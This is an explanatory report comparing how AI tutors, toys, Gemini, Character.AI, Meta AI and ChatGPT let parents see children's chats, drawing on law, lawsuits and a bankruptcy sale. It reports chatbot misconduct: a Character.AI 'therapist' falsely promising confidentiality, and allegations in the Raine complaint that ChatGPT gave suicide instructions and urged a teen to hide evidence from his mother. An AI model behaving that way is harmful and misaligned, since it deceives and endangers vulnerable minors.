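Turning 13 does not give Ida a right to privacy from her parents. COPPA no longer requires the company to show them her messages, but it does not forbid it. The company could keep showing them the messages, switch her to a teenage account that only sends them alerts, or show them nothing. How much privacy she has depends on the company and on what her parents insist on at home.

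If she lives in the UK, the icon stays lit after midnight and her parents can see as much as the product allowed the day before. The company should now explain the monitoring in terms of her rights and her parents' rights. Her ability to make her own data request does not change, because it depends on her understanding. But she can now consent for herself when an online service relies on consent to use her data.

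The UK also has a sharp change, but at 18 rather than 13. An audit checklist in the ICO's *Parental controls* advises companies to remove the controls automatically at that age and to tell both the child and the parent. Telling both would also help at 13. If Ida's parents had approved her account years earlier and assumed they could always ask for her messages, they would at least know that they no longer could.

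Neither system gradually reduces what parents can see as a child gets older. In either country, a company could move Ida's parents from transcripts to summaries when she turns 10 and to safety alerts when she turns 13, but it would have to work out those steps itself.

Congress may raise COPPA's age limit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), the COPPA 2.0 bill would extend similar protections to everyone under 17. It passed the Senate unanimously in March 2026 but had stalled by June. The House passed its own online safety bill that month, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure made its prospects less certain. Raising the age limit would not necessarily let parents read more. As introduced in 2025, COPPA 2.0 let teenagers give their own consent and review their own information, so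 it would have given Tom rights against the company without giving his parents a right to his log.

### Fixed ages or judged maturity

A fixed age is easy to apply because a company needs only the child's birth date. Parents can also find out in advance when the rules will change, and regulators can enforce them. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of COPPA, which would be hard to justify if the violation depended on whether a company had misjudged a 12-year-old's maturity. California's lawmakers have also chosen fixed ages, but they divide the teenage years into brackets.

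Thirteen is a weak guide to parental access because Congress chose it for another purpose. FTC staff explain that younger children are particularly vulnerable to marketers and may not understand what happens to information they give away online. That is a good reason to ask Ida's parents before collecting her data, but it has little to do with when she should be able to ask a private question. During the original rulemaking, the FTC received only one comment on its definition of a child, from the American Psychological Association, which supported it.

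A fixed age limit also depends on users giving their real birth dates. Companies could check ages more thoroughly, but Wiley's *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026) explains that a check may require photo ID or biometric data, and COPPA generally requires a parent's consent before a company collects such data from a child. The FTC has adopted an enforcement policy intended to reduce the legal risk to companies that check ages. The policy would make the line at 13 easier to enforce, but it would not make age a better measure of maturity.

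Basing parental access on maturity instead of age would let a thoughtful 12-year-old keep her questions about puberty private and give more support to a 16-year-old who struggles to recognise danger. But someone has to judge each child's maturity. Parents know their child best, but they also want to see her messages, which gives them a reason to judge her immature. A company could estimate maturity from the way a child writes, but it would have to analyse her private conversations to decide how private they should be. A child who writes badly, or in a second language, might be misjudged and lose privacy.

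Scotland's presumption at 12 offers a way to combine the two. A chatbot company could set a default for each age, and anyone who wanted to depart from it would have to give a reason. This would spare companies from assessing every child. Parents of a child with a learning disability could ask to see more than is usual for her age. A child could also ask for more privacy, though someone other than her parents would need to hear the request.

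The presumption would also have to allow for different kinds of decisions, as health care does when it lets minors consent to some treatments on their own. Understanding a data request is fairly easy, and being able to do it would not show that Tom can judge how much danger he is in on Saturday night.

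## Full transcripts for young children: tutors, toys and Google Gemini

Under COPPA, parents have to ask a company for what their child has typed. Some products for children let parents read the chat log whenever they like, without asking. Google's Gemini, which children under 13 can use with a parent's permission, probably doesn't give parents a log.

### Khanmigo shows both sides

Khanmigo is an AI tutor from Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons. According to Khan Academy's *For parents*, a parent can subscribe for $4 a month and add up to 10 children. Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* explains that a parent can open a child's page and click "Chat History" to see every past conversation, with a full transcript of the child's questions and Khanmigo's replies. The instructions don't give an age at which parents start to see less, so Tom's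 parents would see as much as Ida's.

Pictures are an exception because Khan Academy doesn't store them. If a child uploads a photo of a maths problem, parents see an icon and a short description written by AI, and they have to trust that the description is accurate.

Khanmigo's moderation software checks messages and images for anything inappropriate, harmful or unsafe. When it flags something, it puts a red notice under the conversation and alerts an adult by email and on Khan Academy. *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains which adult is alerted.

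| How the child got Khanmigo | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|
| Through a parent | The parent |
| Through a school district, while working on a Khanmigo assignment | The teacher who set the assignment |
| Through a school district, at any other time | The primary teacher of every class the district has synced with Khan Academy |
| Through a school district, with a serious flag | The same teachers, plus administrators if the district has asked for this |

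Parents who connect their account to a child's school account can read flagged chats, but they don't receive the alerts. Suppose Ida has Khanmigo through her school and types a message on Saturday about hurting herself. Her teacher gets an email but may not open it until Monday. Ida's parents get no alert, although the message is in her chat history with a red notice under it.

An alert about Tom's message could reach his maths, English and history teachers at once. None of them could tell from the format how urgent it was, because Khan Academy sends teachers the same kind of alert for every flag and labels serious ones only in its emails to administrators.

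Khan Academy says in an undated help article, *What safety features does Khanmigo have*, that it clearly tells every child that parents, and teachers where relevant, can see the chat history. The company also limits how much anyone can use Khanmigo in a day because it has found that the AI behaves worse in long sessions, and this limit also gives parents less to read.

### PinwheelAsk keeps what the child deletes

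PinwheelAsk, formerly PinwheelGPT, is a chatbot for ages 7 to 12 made by Pinwheel, which also makes phones for children. It gives simple answers with no links or images. According to Pinwheel's *Kid-friendly AI Chatbot*, parents can monitor chats from an app or any web browser. The first 20 conversations a month are free, and unlimited use costs $5.99 a month.

Parents can even read chats that the child has deleted. That makes sense for a 7-year-old, who might delete a conversation by accident or because it frightened her. A 12-year-old who deletes a question about her period will assume it is gone. Pinwheel promotes the monitoring to parents in its launch announcement and on its product page, but neither mentions telling the child. The UK's Children's Code would call for a clear sign to the child that she is being monitored.

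Pinwheel suggests that parents use the log to clarify answers and talk about what their child is curious about. A parent who follows that advice will soon reveal that they read the log. But a parent can also read it for years without mentioning it. Pinwheel gives parents the same view when their child is 12 as when the child is 7.

### Toys that talk, and Alexa

An AI toy records what a child says, sends it to a language model and speaks the reply. Many children who use these toys are too young to type. Bondu markets its talking toy for ages 3 to 9, and families manage the toy and its conversations through a phone app. Miko sells a robot, the Miko 3, for ages 5 to 10. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reported that researchers from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that the robot's chatbot could be turned off completely. The group's previous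 survey had found few parental controls in some other toys, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

A toy's log is also less reliable than a typed one. Common Sense Media found that AI toys switch on at the wrong moment, miss things said to them and struggle with some children's speech. A transcript might leave out what Ida said, or include her parents talking in the same room. Common Sense Media also found that the "parental insights" some apps offer into a child's development were frequently inaccurate.

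Parents have good reason to check the replies. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested AI toys, 27% of their outputs were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and risky behaviour. A parent could reasonably decide to return such a toy rather than monitor it.

Fewer families may soon face this choice. More than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, and late in 2026 the advocacy group Fairplay reported that Amazon had removed children's AI toys from Miko, Curio and several other brands. Giella reports that California will suspend the manufacture and sale of certain AI companion toys for under-16s for four years from 1 January 2027. New York's five-year suspension begins on 22 February and covers certain toys for children aged 12 and younger. Both laws target sales, so families can presumably keep using toys they already own.

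Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, has a children's mode with profiles for ages 2 to 12, according to ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*. Before a parent can turn the mode on, Amazon asks for verifiable consent through a payment card's verification code or a code sent by text message.

Parents can use the Alexa app or their privacy settings to review what a child has said to Alexa, but they can't do this in Amazon's Parent Dashboard. The dashboard is for calls and messages with approved contacts, smart home controls and "skills", which are Alexa's version of apps. A parent who checks only the dashboard could easily think they had seen everything. Parents can also review voice interactions from Explore with Alexa, a feature of Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant that runs on generative AI. Amazon doesn't say in its instructions whether the child is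 told, or whether the record includes Alexa's answers.

### Gemini leaves parents little to read

A child under 13 can use Gemini only after a parent turns it on in Family Link, Google's parental control app. Google emails the parent when the child first uses it, and the parent can turn it off at any time. Google doesn't offer Gemini to supervised accounts in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

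Parents learn from the email that their child has started using Gemini, but not what the child types afterwards. Google's instructions don't describe any way to read chats in Family Link or any safety alert. Google's *The world’s information, safely explored* (2026) promotes Family Link's time limits, app approvals and location sharing but doesn't mention reviewing chats. Children under 13 can't use the Keep Activity setting, which saves a user's Gemini chats to their account.

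Parents' one other option is to sign in to the child's account. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* says they can see the child's information this way, and can reset the password if they don't remember it. They would see only what the account had saved. Without Keep Activity, that probably includes no past Gemini chats, although a parent could still read a conversation open on the screen.

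Google may still hold some of what the child typed. According to the same disclosure, Google collects information when a child enters a query in Gemini, but neither the disclosure nor the Gemini instructions give a retention period for a child's chats. Parents in the United States could use their right under COPPA to review the messages, but Google may have deleted them before the request arrives. Ida's parents should assume that they won't be able to read her Saturday messages on Sunday.

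| Product | Ages | What parents can read later | Does the child know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | No age limit given for the parent's view | Both sides of every conversation | Yes, according to Khan Academy |
| PinwheelAsk | 7–12 | Every chat, including deleted ones | Pinwheel doesn't say |
| Alexa for children | 2–12 | Individual voice interactions | Amazon doesn't say |
| Gemini with a supervised account | Under 13 | Probably nothing | There is probably no log to know about |

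At 13, Ida could choose to end her parents' supervision of her Google account. The age restriction on Keep Activity would also end at that age, so the account could start keeping a history of her chats.

### What deletion protects

If Google keeps no history of Ida's chats, nobody can steal them later, and a brother who borrows her tablet can't read them. This also protects her friend's privacy, because Ida's complaints about her aren't saved. And Ida can't get into trouble next month for something she typed in anger today.

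Without transcripts, Ida's parents can't check on Gemini or on Ida. Google admits that its filters are imperfect and asks families to report bad answers. But if Gemini gives Ida dangerous advice while she is alone, she may not realise it is dangerous. Her parents can't report an answer they never saw, and they would have only a 7-year-old's account of the conversation.

As a middle ground between keeping everything and keeping nothing, a company could store conversations for two weeks and then delete them. If Ida's parents got an alert on Saturday, they could look back and read about Wednesday's quarrel with her best friend, which might help explain the alert. A company can also keep less of each conversation, as Khan Academy does when it replaces a photo with a description.

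Common Sense Media found that many parents want AI toys to save no data, while more than half of the parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study asked for transcripts. These were different groups, but one parent could easily want a full transcript at home and nothing kept on the company's servers. A toy maker could come close to that by sending the transcript to the parent's phone and deleting its own copy, although the company that runs the language model might still keep one.

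### 50,000 conversations behind a Google login

Bondu shows what can go wrong when a company keeps the log. Thacker (2026), in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, describes examining the company in January 2026 after a neighbour, who had ordered two of its toys for her children, asked him as a security researcher whether they were safe. His first impression was good because the toys were expensive and the company's website had a safety page and mentioned two certifications.

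Thacker asked another researcher, Joel Margolis, to help. About half an hour into his search, Margolis found a Bondu website with a button labelled "Login with Google". It was the company's administration panel, not the parents' portal he had expected, and anyone with a Google account could get in.

The panel contained the transcripts of children's conversations with their toys. In a letter to the company, US Senator Hassan (2026) put the number at more than 50,000, citing reporting by *Wired*. The panel also showed children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, the names of family members, and the goals parents had set for their children. The researchers could have restarted the toys or changed their software. A separate flaw let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID number.

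Margolis emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 pm on 10 January and contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn about an hour later. He sent the chief executive a full report at 6:44 pm. Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes later and had fixed both flaws by the next day. It checked its access records and found no sign that anyone except the two researchers had got in without permission.

No child seems to have been harmed, but the information would have helped someone who wanted to hurt one. A stranger who knew a girl's birthday, her brother's name and what she called her toy could pass for a family friend. Her parents could not have spotted the problem from the app, and the certifications and other things they might have checked had reassured a professional.

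Bondu would have kept the transcripts even if parents couldn't see them, because it also used past conversations to give the toy's language model context for new ones. The transcripts would have been on the same servers, behind the same login, so parents' access shouldn't be blamed for the exposure. Bondu did limit the damage by deleting audio recordings after a set period. It could have put a similar limit on text, though that would have shortened the toy's memory.

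Bondu's staff were a risk even without the flaw. Thacker reports that everyone at the company helped with customer support and so could see the data. Senator Hassan asked how many employees had access and how long the company kept transcripts, and parents could ask the same questions before buying a toy. Hassan also asked whether Bondu monitored the logs for signs of abuse. Monitoring is harder to reconcile with privacy, because a person or a program has to go through what children say.

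### Reading everything until about 10

Young children can't be expected to protect themselves. Rachel Franz of Fairplay called that expectation "ridiculous" in a statement about AI toys quoted by Michigan Public. Google tells parents to remind children not to type their address or the name of their school, but a 7-year-old may forget the rule when she tells the chatbot about her day. She would also struggle to notice a wrong answer. A parent who reads the log can find both the personal details and the errors, but only afterward.

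Ida has less to lose than Tom if a parent reads her chats. But if her father reads her question about two girls getting married and gets angry, she may stop asking both him and the chatbot questions. For a child whose father hits her, a log he can read is dangerous at any age. A school account on Khanmigo helps a little, because a teacher would get the alert, but the father could still read the chat if his account was connected to hers.

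Reading transcripts also takes time. Ida's 50 minutes of typing would take a few minutes to read each week, but a talking toy produces much more text. Someone who reads twice as fast as people speak would need half an hour for every hour of conversation, and a family may have several children. Most of the text would be subtraction and stories about dragons, so a tired parent could easily miss an important line.

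Companies can reduce how much parents have to read. Khanmigo's red notices show parents where to look first, but a parent who reads only the marked conversations depends entirely on the moderation software. An AI summary is even quicker to read, and Pinwheel's *Quickly Understand Your Child’s Text Conversations With Our New AI Tool* describes one for messages between people. But a summary of Saturday's chat might leave out Ida's exact words.

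Parents can avoid much of this by using the chatbot with their child. Google recommends that parents explore Gemini with their child and supervise its use, and Common Sense Media considers direct observation and conversation irreplaceable. If Ida asks whether she can climb on the roof to see the stars, a parent sitting beside her can answer before the chatbot does. Ida knows her parent is there, and nobody has to store the conversation.

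Using a chatbot with a child takes up an adult's whole attention, and many parents hand over a tablet because they need to cook dinner. Hardly any of the parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study asked to use the chatbot with their child. A speaker in the kitchen is a reasonable compromise, since a parent can half-listen while doing something else. A toy that a child takes to bed is much harder to supervise.

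For a child of 5 or 6, using the chatbot with a parent seems better than having the parent read a transcript, and a product that the child can use only with an adult hardly needs a log. Transcripts become more useful at about 7 or 8, when children start to read and type alone. Full access for parents is a sensible default at that age, provided that the child knows about it and the company deletes the log after a few weeks. Parents could read some of the log with the child, who would learn more about what they can see that way than from any company notice.

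The case for full transcripts weakens from about age 10, as more children begin to ask about their bodies and feelings. The exact age is a matter of judgement, and some children will need more privacy earlier or more help later. But PinwheelAsk gives a 12-year-old no more privacy than a 7-year-old, and it would be easy to let parents of older children switch from transcripts to alerts.

### Whether parents read the logs

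All of this assumes that parents look at the transcripts. Khan Academy, Pinwheel and Amazon explain how to open a child's history, but their instructions don't include figures for how many parents do. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Driscoll and colleagues' study, in which about half the parents of chatbot users had monitored or adjusted that use. That half includes parents who only changed a setting, and people who volunteer for a study about children and chatbots may be more attentive than most.

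The companies could tell from their own records how many parents read transcripts, since a parent has to sign in to open one. They could publish the share who do so in a typical month, by the child's age, without revealing anything about any family. The figures would also show how often an alert prompts a parent to read the conversation. This matters because a stored transcript carries the same security risk whether or not parents read it.

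If few parents looked at the log, a company could ask those who hadn't opened it for two months whether they still wanted it. If they said no, the company could delete the old conversations and keep sending alerts. Treating silence as a no would be riskier, because parents who ignore such messages may also be the ones who would not notice that their child is in trouble.

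## Usage reports and topic lists for teenagers: Character.AI and Meta AI

Usage reports and topic lists both leave out a teenager's messages. Character.AI began sending parents a usage report in March 2025, and Meta launched a topic list in April 2026.

### Hours and names, once a week

Character.AI users create characters and publish them for other people to chat with. The service's tool for parents, Parental Insights, was a weekly email. According to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025), it gave the teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they had used most that week, and the time spent with each, but not the messages.

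Parents got Character.AI's usage report by email only if their teenager set it up. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes instructions from Character.AI's Safety Center for teenagers to enter a parent's email address under "Preferences". To stop the emails, the teenager had to ask to remove the address, and the parent had to approve. Teenagers who knew this beforehand might never add a parent's address.

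A teenager could also get around the usage report. When reporters at the news site Futurism turned the report off from a decoy teen account, the parent got an email. But the parent got no immediate alert when they signed out and switched to a new account, which took little more than a working email address. The next weekly email might have shown a drop in use, but a parent could easily mistake that for lost interest.

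A daily average also doesn't show when a teenager was chatting. Tom's four hours in the week come to 34 minutes a day, whether he chats a little every evening or stays up chatting for three of those hours on Saturday night.

### What the report could have shown in the Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that he had a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. The character was modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, according to MEXC's *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen's suicide linked to chatbot* (2026). Setzer's mother sued, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his death. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle this and other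 families' lawsuits, which would leave the allegations untested at trial.

The weekly report did not exist when he died. If it had, and if he had chosen to share it, his mother could have seen how much time he spent on the service and how much of it he spent chatting with the Daenerys Targaryen character. Many hours with one character would have given her a reason to ask him about it.

She could not have learned from the email that the relationship was sexual, or whether he had mentioned suicide. A boy who likes *Game of Thrones* might spend hours acting out battles with the same character, and his parents would get the same email. Her email would also have come on a fixed day, even if that week's conversations were urgent.

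### When the character's name is the secret

Suppose Tom had spread his week over four characters. The names and times here are invented.

| Character | Time this week |
|---|---|
| English Tutor | 40 minutes |
| Best Friend | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Coming Out Coach | 30 minutes |
| Therapist | 1 hour 30 minutes |

Tom's parents can't read his messages, but the third row of the report, for Thursday, shows what he was keeping from them. The fourth row, for Saturday, shows that he is confiding in a chatbot, but not that he cut himself last winter.

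Names are also unreliable because a character's creator chooses its name. If the coach were called "Alex", Tom's parents would learn nothing from the name. If Tom opened "Therapist" to make fun of it with a friend, they might worry for no reason.

Character.AI could have replaced characters' names with broad types, such as "tutor" or "companion". That would have hidden the subject of Tom's chats with the coach. In a case like Setzer's, a parent would have learned more from "romantic companion" than from "Daenerys Targaryen", though the label would also have exposed a teenager whose romantic role-play was harmless.

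An undated Character.AI help article, republished by the age-verification company k-ID, describes a version of the parental report that leaves out characters' names. Parents get daily screen time totals and a weekly digest of them, but can't use the connection to their teenager's account to set a limit. Leaving out the names keeps private which characters a teenager talks to, but it also means parents can't tell an hour with a tutor character from an hour with a therapist character.

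Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in late November 2025, which may have ended conversations for most registered teenagers. Those who had registered with an adult's birth date might escape the ban. The Kentucky Attorney General points out in a complaint against the company that the ban was not complete, since under-18s could still use features such as Stories. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists Character.AI's reports for parents as still available after the change.

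### The chats that parents never saw went up for sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The company put its app up for auction together with its users' accounts and chat histories.

*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General, summarises a filing in which 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. The filing covers more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and physicians. The company was also selling the risk scores it had given to users it flagged. So Character.AI had assessed which users were in danger, while its weekly email gave parents the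 time their children spent and the names of the characters they talked to.

Users had reason to expect more privacy, since Character.AI stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. One of its "therapist" chatbots went further and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). A teenager could easily believe that, but the chatbot had no power to keep the promise.

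Character.AI's written policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. The office asked the court for a privacy ombudsman. Oregon's attorney general announced in November that the state had secured an independent, court-appointed monitor to review the sale (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

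The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI picked it. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the bidder's proposed $10 million agreement neither required it to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use the data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer confidential, but named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors after the judge made disclosure a condition.

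Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

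Adults' chat histories will move to the buyer so that adults can keep using their accounts. Character.AI says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. That is a large concession to the states, but it leaves unclear what will happen to at least three groups of chats.

- Minors who claimed to be adults. The figure of 2.1 million counts only accounts "declared under 18", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. If Tom had said he was 19, his chats would probably go to the buyer with the adults'.
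- Users who have turned 18 since. A student who is 18 now may have written to a "therapist" at 16. The states asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, but the company's announcement refers to under-18 users.
- The chats left behind. Character.AI doesn't explain in the announcement whether it will delete them, or when.

The weekly email kept Tom's words from his parents, which might be why he agreed to it, but it didn't limit how long the company stored those words or who could buy the company. He may care more about his father reading them than about an investment firm in New York owning them, and he'd be entitled to that view. He should at least know that the email gives him privacy only from his parents.

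His parents would have struggled to protect him because they couldn't tell from a list of minutes how sensitive the stored chats were. They could have asked the company to delete everything without knowing what was in it, but the states warned that the buyer wouldn't have had to honour that request under the terms first proposed. It would have been safer for Character.AI to give teenagers time to save copies of their old chats, then delete them when it ended open-ended chat for teenagers. A year later, the company still held chat histories that had to be excluded from a sale.

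### How Meta's topic list works

Meta's topic list covers Meta AI, the assistant built into its apps. Teenagers can't chat with AI characters there, so the list can't reveal anything about them through a character's name. Parents get the list only if they have set up supervision of the teenager's account. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* and its launch post, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, describe the feature.

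1. The teenager asks Meta AI something in Instagram, Facebook or Messenger.
2. Meta assigns the question to one of 16 topics. A question about photosynthesis becomes "Academics", and one about an after-school snack becomes "Lifestyle". A message like "hey" may be too short to get a topic.
3. The parent opens the Insights tab and sees the topics from the last seven days in that app, up to a maximum of 10. The teenager can see them too.
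4. The parent can tap a topic to see the categories within it.

Parents do not see the questions or the replies, but they do see the topic of a question even if Meta AI declined to answer it. Meta AI is designed not to discuss suicide, eating disorders, romance or sex with teenagers, and to point them to help where appropriate. If Meta listed only the topics of questions it answered, parents would not see the subjects most likely to worry them. The drawback is that a teenager may get no answer to an embarrassing question and still have its topic reported.

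The fourth step does not tell parents which sub-topic their teenager raised. Meta's launch post says that parents can tap "Health and Wellbeing" to see categories such as fitness, physical health and mental health. But the help page explains that when a teenager raises any sub-topic, Meta shows the main topic and "all possible sub-topics". The two accounts are consistent if tapping opens a fixed description of the topic. A parent may therefore see "mental health" listed when the teenager asked only about fitness.

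### Coding on Tuesday, sexuality on Thursday

Suppose Ida is now 15 and her parents supervise her Instagram account. If she asks Meta AI on Tuesday how to code a website and on Thursday how girls know whether they like other girls, her parents see a topic for each question.

| Her question | Topic | What her parents find when they tap it |
|---|---|---|
| How to code a website | Technology | Coding, data management, electronics, social media, tech support |
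| How girls know whether they like girls | Probably Relationships | Couples, families, friendships, interactions with AI, parenting, relationship struggles, self-identity, community relationships |

Meta has no topic called "Sexuality", and the closest sub-topic seems to be "self-identity". That is one of eight sub-topics, so Ida could instead have been asking about a quarrel with a friend. Meta's example for "Relationships" is a question about a boy whose siblings ignore him.

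But the eight are not equally likely. Ida's parents can rule out "parenting" and will weigh the others by what they already know about her. Her mother has never thought about Ida's sexuality and would say there is a 5% chance that Ida asked about it this week. Her father has noticed how Ida reacts when a girl from her swimming club texts, and would say 50%.

The less often the topic appears in weeks when Ida asks nothing about her sexuality, the more its appearance should raise the odds that she has asked. Seeing it doubles the odds if it appears in half of those weeks, and multiplies them by 10 if it appears in only a tenth. The table applies Bayes' rule to these invented figures, assuming that the topic always appears when she does ask.

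| What her parents see | How often they see it in other weeks | Her mother's estimate (5% before) | Her father's estimate (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Half of them | 10% | 67% |
| Relationships | 1 in 10 | 34% | 91% |
| Self-identity, if Meta showed it separately | 1 in 50 | 72% | 98% |

As the last row shows, Meta makes it harder for parents to guess what a teenager discussed by listing every sub-topic. If parents saw "self-identity" alone, even a mother with no suspicions would probably guess what Ida had asked about. She can infer little from the broad topic unless Ida rarely asks about people. A girl who normally uses Meta AI only for coding is the most exposed, because one unusual topic stands out.

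In the second row, Ida's father is close to certain, even though Meta showed him very little. Reporting only the broad topic protects Ida from a parent who isn't wondering about her, but much less from one who already is, and that may be the parent she worries about most.

He could also be wrong. If Ida had asked about a friend's divorce, her father would see the same topic and the same eight sub-topics, including "self-identity", which might catch his eye. Pointing to the list wouldn't clear up the mistake, so she would have to show him the transcript after all.

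Topics stay on the list for a week, but a parent who checks every evening may notice "Relationships" appear on Thursday, the day Ida came home upset, and so have a better idea of what she discussed. Meta could prevent this by updating the list only once a week. The list would still be almost as useful to parents who want something to talk about.

Tom's question on Thursday about being gay would be better hidden. It would probably appear as "Relationships", as would his row with his father on Wednesday, so his father would already have an explanation for the topic.

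### The alert Meta announced

If Tom writes about cutting himself, his parents would probably see only the topic "Health and Well-being", and only if they opened the tab. That topic also covers physical health, healthcare and substance use, so a question about a sprained ankle would look the same.

In its launch post, Meta said it was developing alerts for parents whose teenagers try to talk to Meta AI about suicide or self-harm. It gave no launch date, and its help page for the topic list doesn't mention the alerts, so it is unclear whether they have started. Parents can't count on a warning unless Meta has confirmed that alerts are active for their account.

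By Meta's description, an attempt to start such a conversation would trigger an alert, so Tom's message could set one off even if Meta AI refused to discuss the topic. Meta did not say whether a single message would count, whether a person would check it first or what parents would be told. OpenAI already sends parents safety notifications for ChatGPT without letting them read the chats.

### How many families would see any of this

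Meta reports that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision has more than doubled since last year, but it doesn't give the number. Enrollment could have grown from 2% of teenagers to 5%, or from 20% to 50%. The launch post also doesn't include the number of parents who use supervision after setting it up.

Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the topic list reaches many families or only a small group of attentive ones. Parents see the list only if they set up supervision, and those who do may already talk to their teenagers more than most.

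### Too vague to help, or just enough to talk about

The obvious complaint about Meta's topics is that they are too vague for parents to act on. "Health and Well-being" could mean a sprained ankle or self-harm. Parents who react every time it appears will soon exhaust themselves and their children, but if they learn to ignore it, they will also ignore it when the problem is serious.

Meta says the list is meant to "open a door for conversation". The company worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on 11 questions for parents to ask, and it suggests that parents look at the topics with their teenager instead of alone. On this view, the list's vagueness is an advantage, because a parent who wants to know what Ida asked has to ask her, and she can decide how much to tell.

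This is a fair reason to keep the topics broad but a weaker reason to have the list, because only one of the 11 questions uses it. Without a supervision tool, parents could still ask the other 10, such as whether their teenager would tell them if AI said something that made the teenager uncomfortable. Parents who have never talked to their teenager about chatbots may need a prompt, but Meta could send them the questions without the topics.

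The only question that uses the list begins, "I noticed you've been looking into [topic] lately." If the topic is "Technology", this is a friendly way to ask about Ida's website. But if it is "Relationships", she has to tell her parents about Thursday, lie or refuse to answer, and refusing may confirm what her father suspects. Meta advises parents to stay calm if something sensitive comes up, but that helps only after Ida has had to choose.

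Meta could test whether the list leads to better conversations. It could give some families both the topics and the questions and others only the questions, then ask the teenagers a few months later whether they had told their parents more. If the two groups gave similar answers, sharing the topics would be reducing teenagers' privacy somewhat without improving the conversations.

Meta could also vary the list by age, since the one it describes is the same for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. "Relationships" would be the first topic to drop for older teenagers, because parents would learn much from it only if they already suspected something. Meta would have to drop it for everyone above a certain age, because if teenagers could choose to hide it, parents would notice when their own child had.

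## Alerts without transcripts: ChatGPT's parental controls

A parent who links their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can't read the chats or see which topics came up, but OpenAI promises to alert the parent if a conversation suggests serious danger. It announced these alerts a week after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company over his death.

### What Adam Raine's parents didn't know

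Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and within a few months he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), that ChatGPT gave him instructions for suicide, advised him against confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. They found the conversations only when they searched his devices after his death.

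OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used ChatGPT.

Whoever is right about the cause, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had picked up a good deal that his parents hadn't.

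| What OpenAI's systems recorded, according to the complaint | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

If OpenAI had sent an alert for every flagged message, Adam's parents would have received 377. If it had sent alerts only for messages flagged with more than 90% confidence, they would have received 23, or roughly one a week from December to April. Any of those alerts would have told them something they didn't know. Even a usage report might have worried them, because his sessions often ran past 2 am.

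The software did worse on some single messages. A photograph Adam uploaded shortly before he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had been writing about suicide for months. His parents argue that OpenAI could have looked for patterns across whole conversations, where the warning signs were much clearer.

Adam also seems to have wanted someone to notice. In March he told ChatGPT that he had tried to let his mother see a sign of a suicide attempt, and that she hadn't said anything. Three days later he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him. ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence hidden. A teenager in that position would lose little privacy from an alert, and might be hoping for one.

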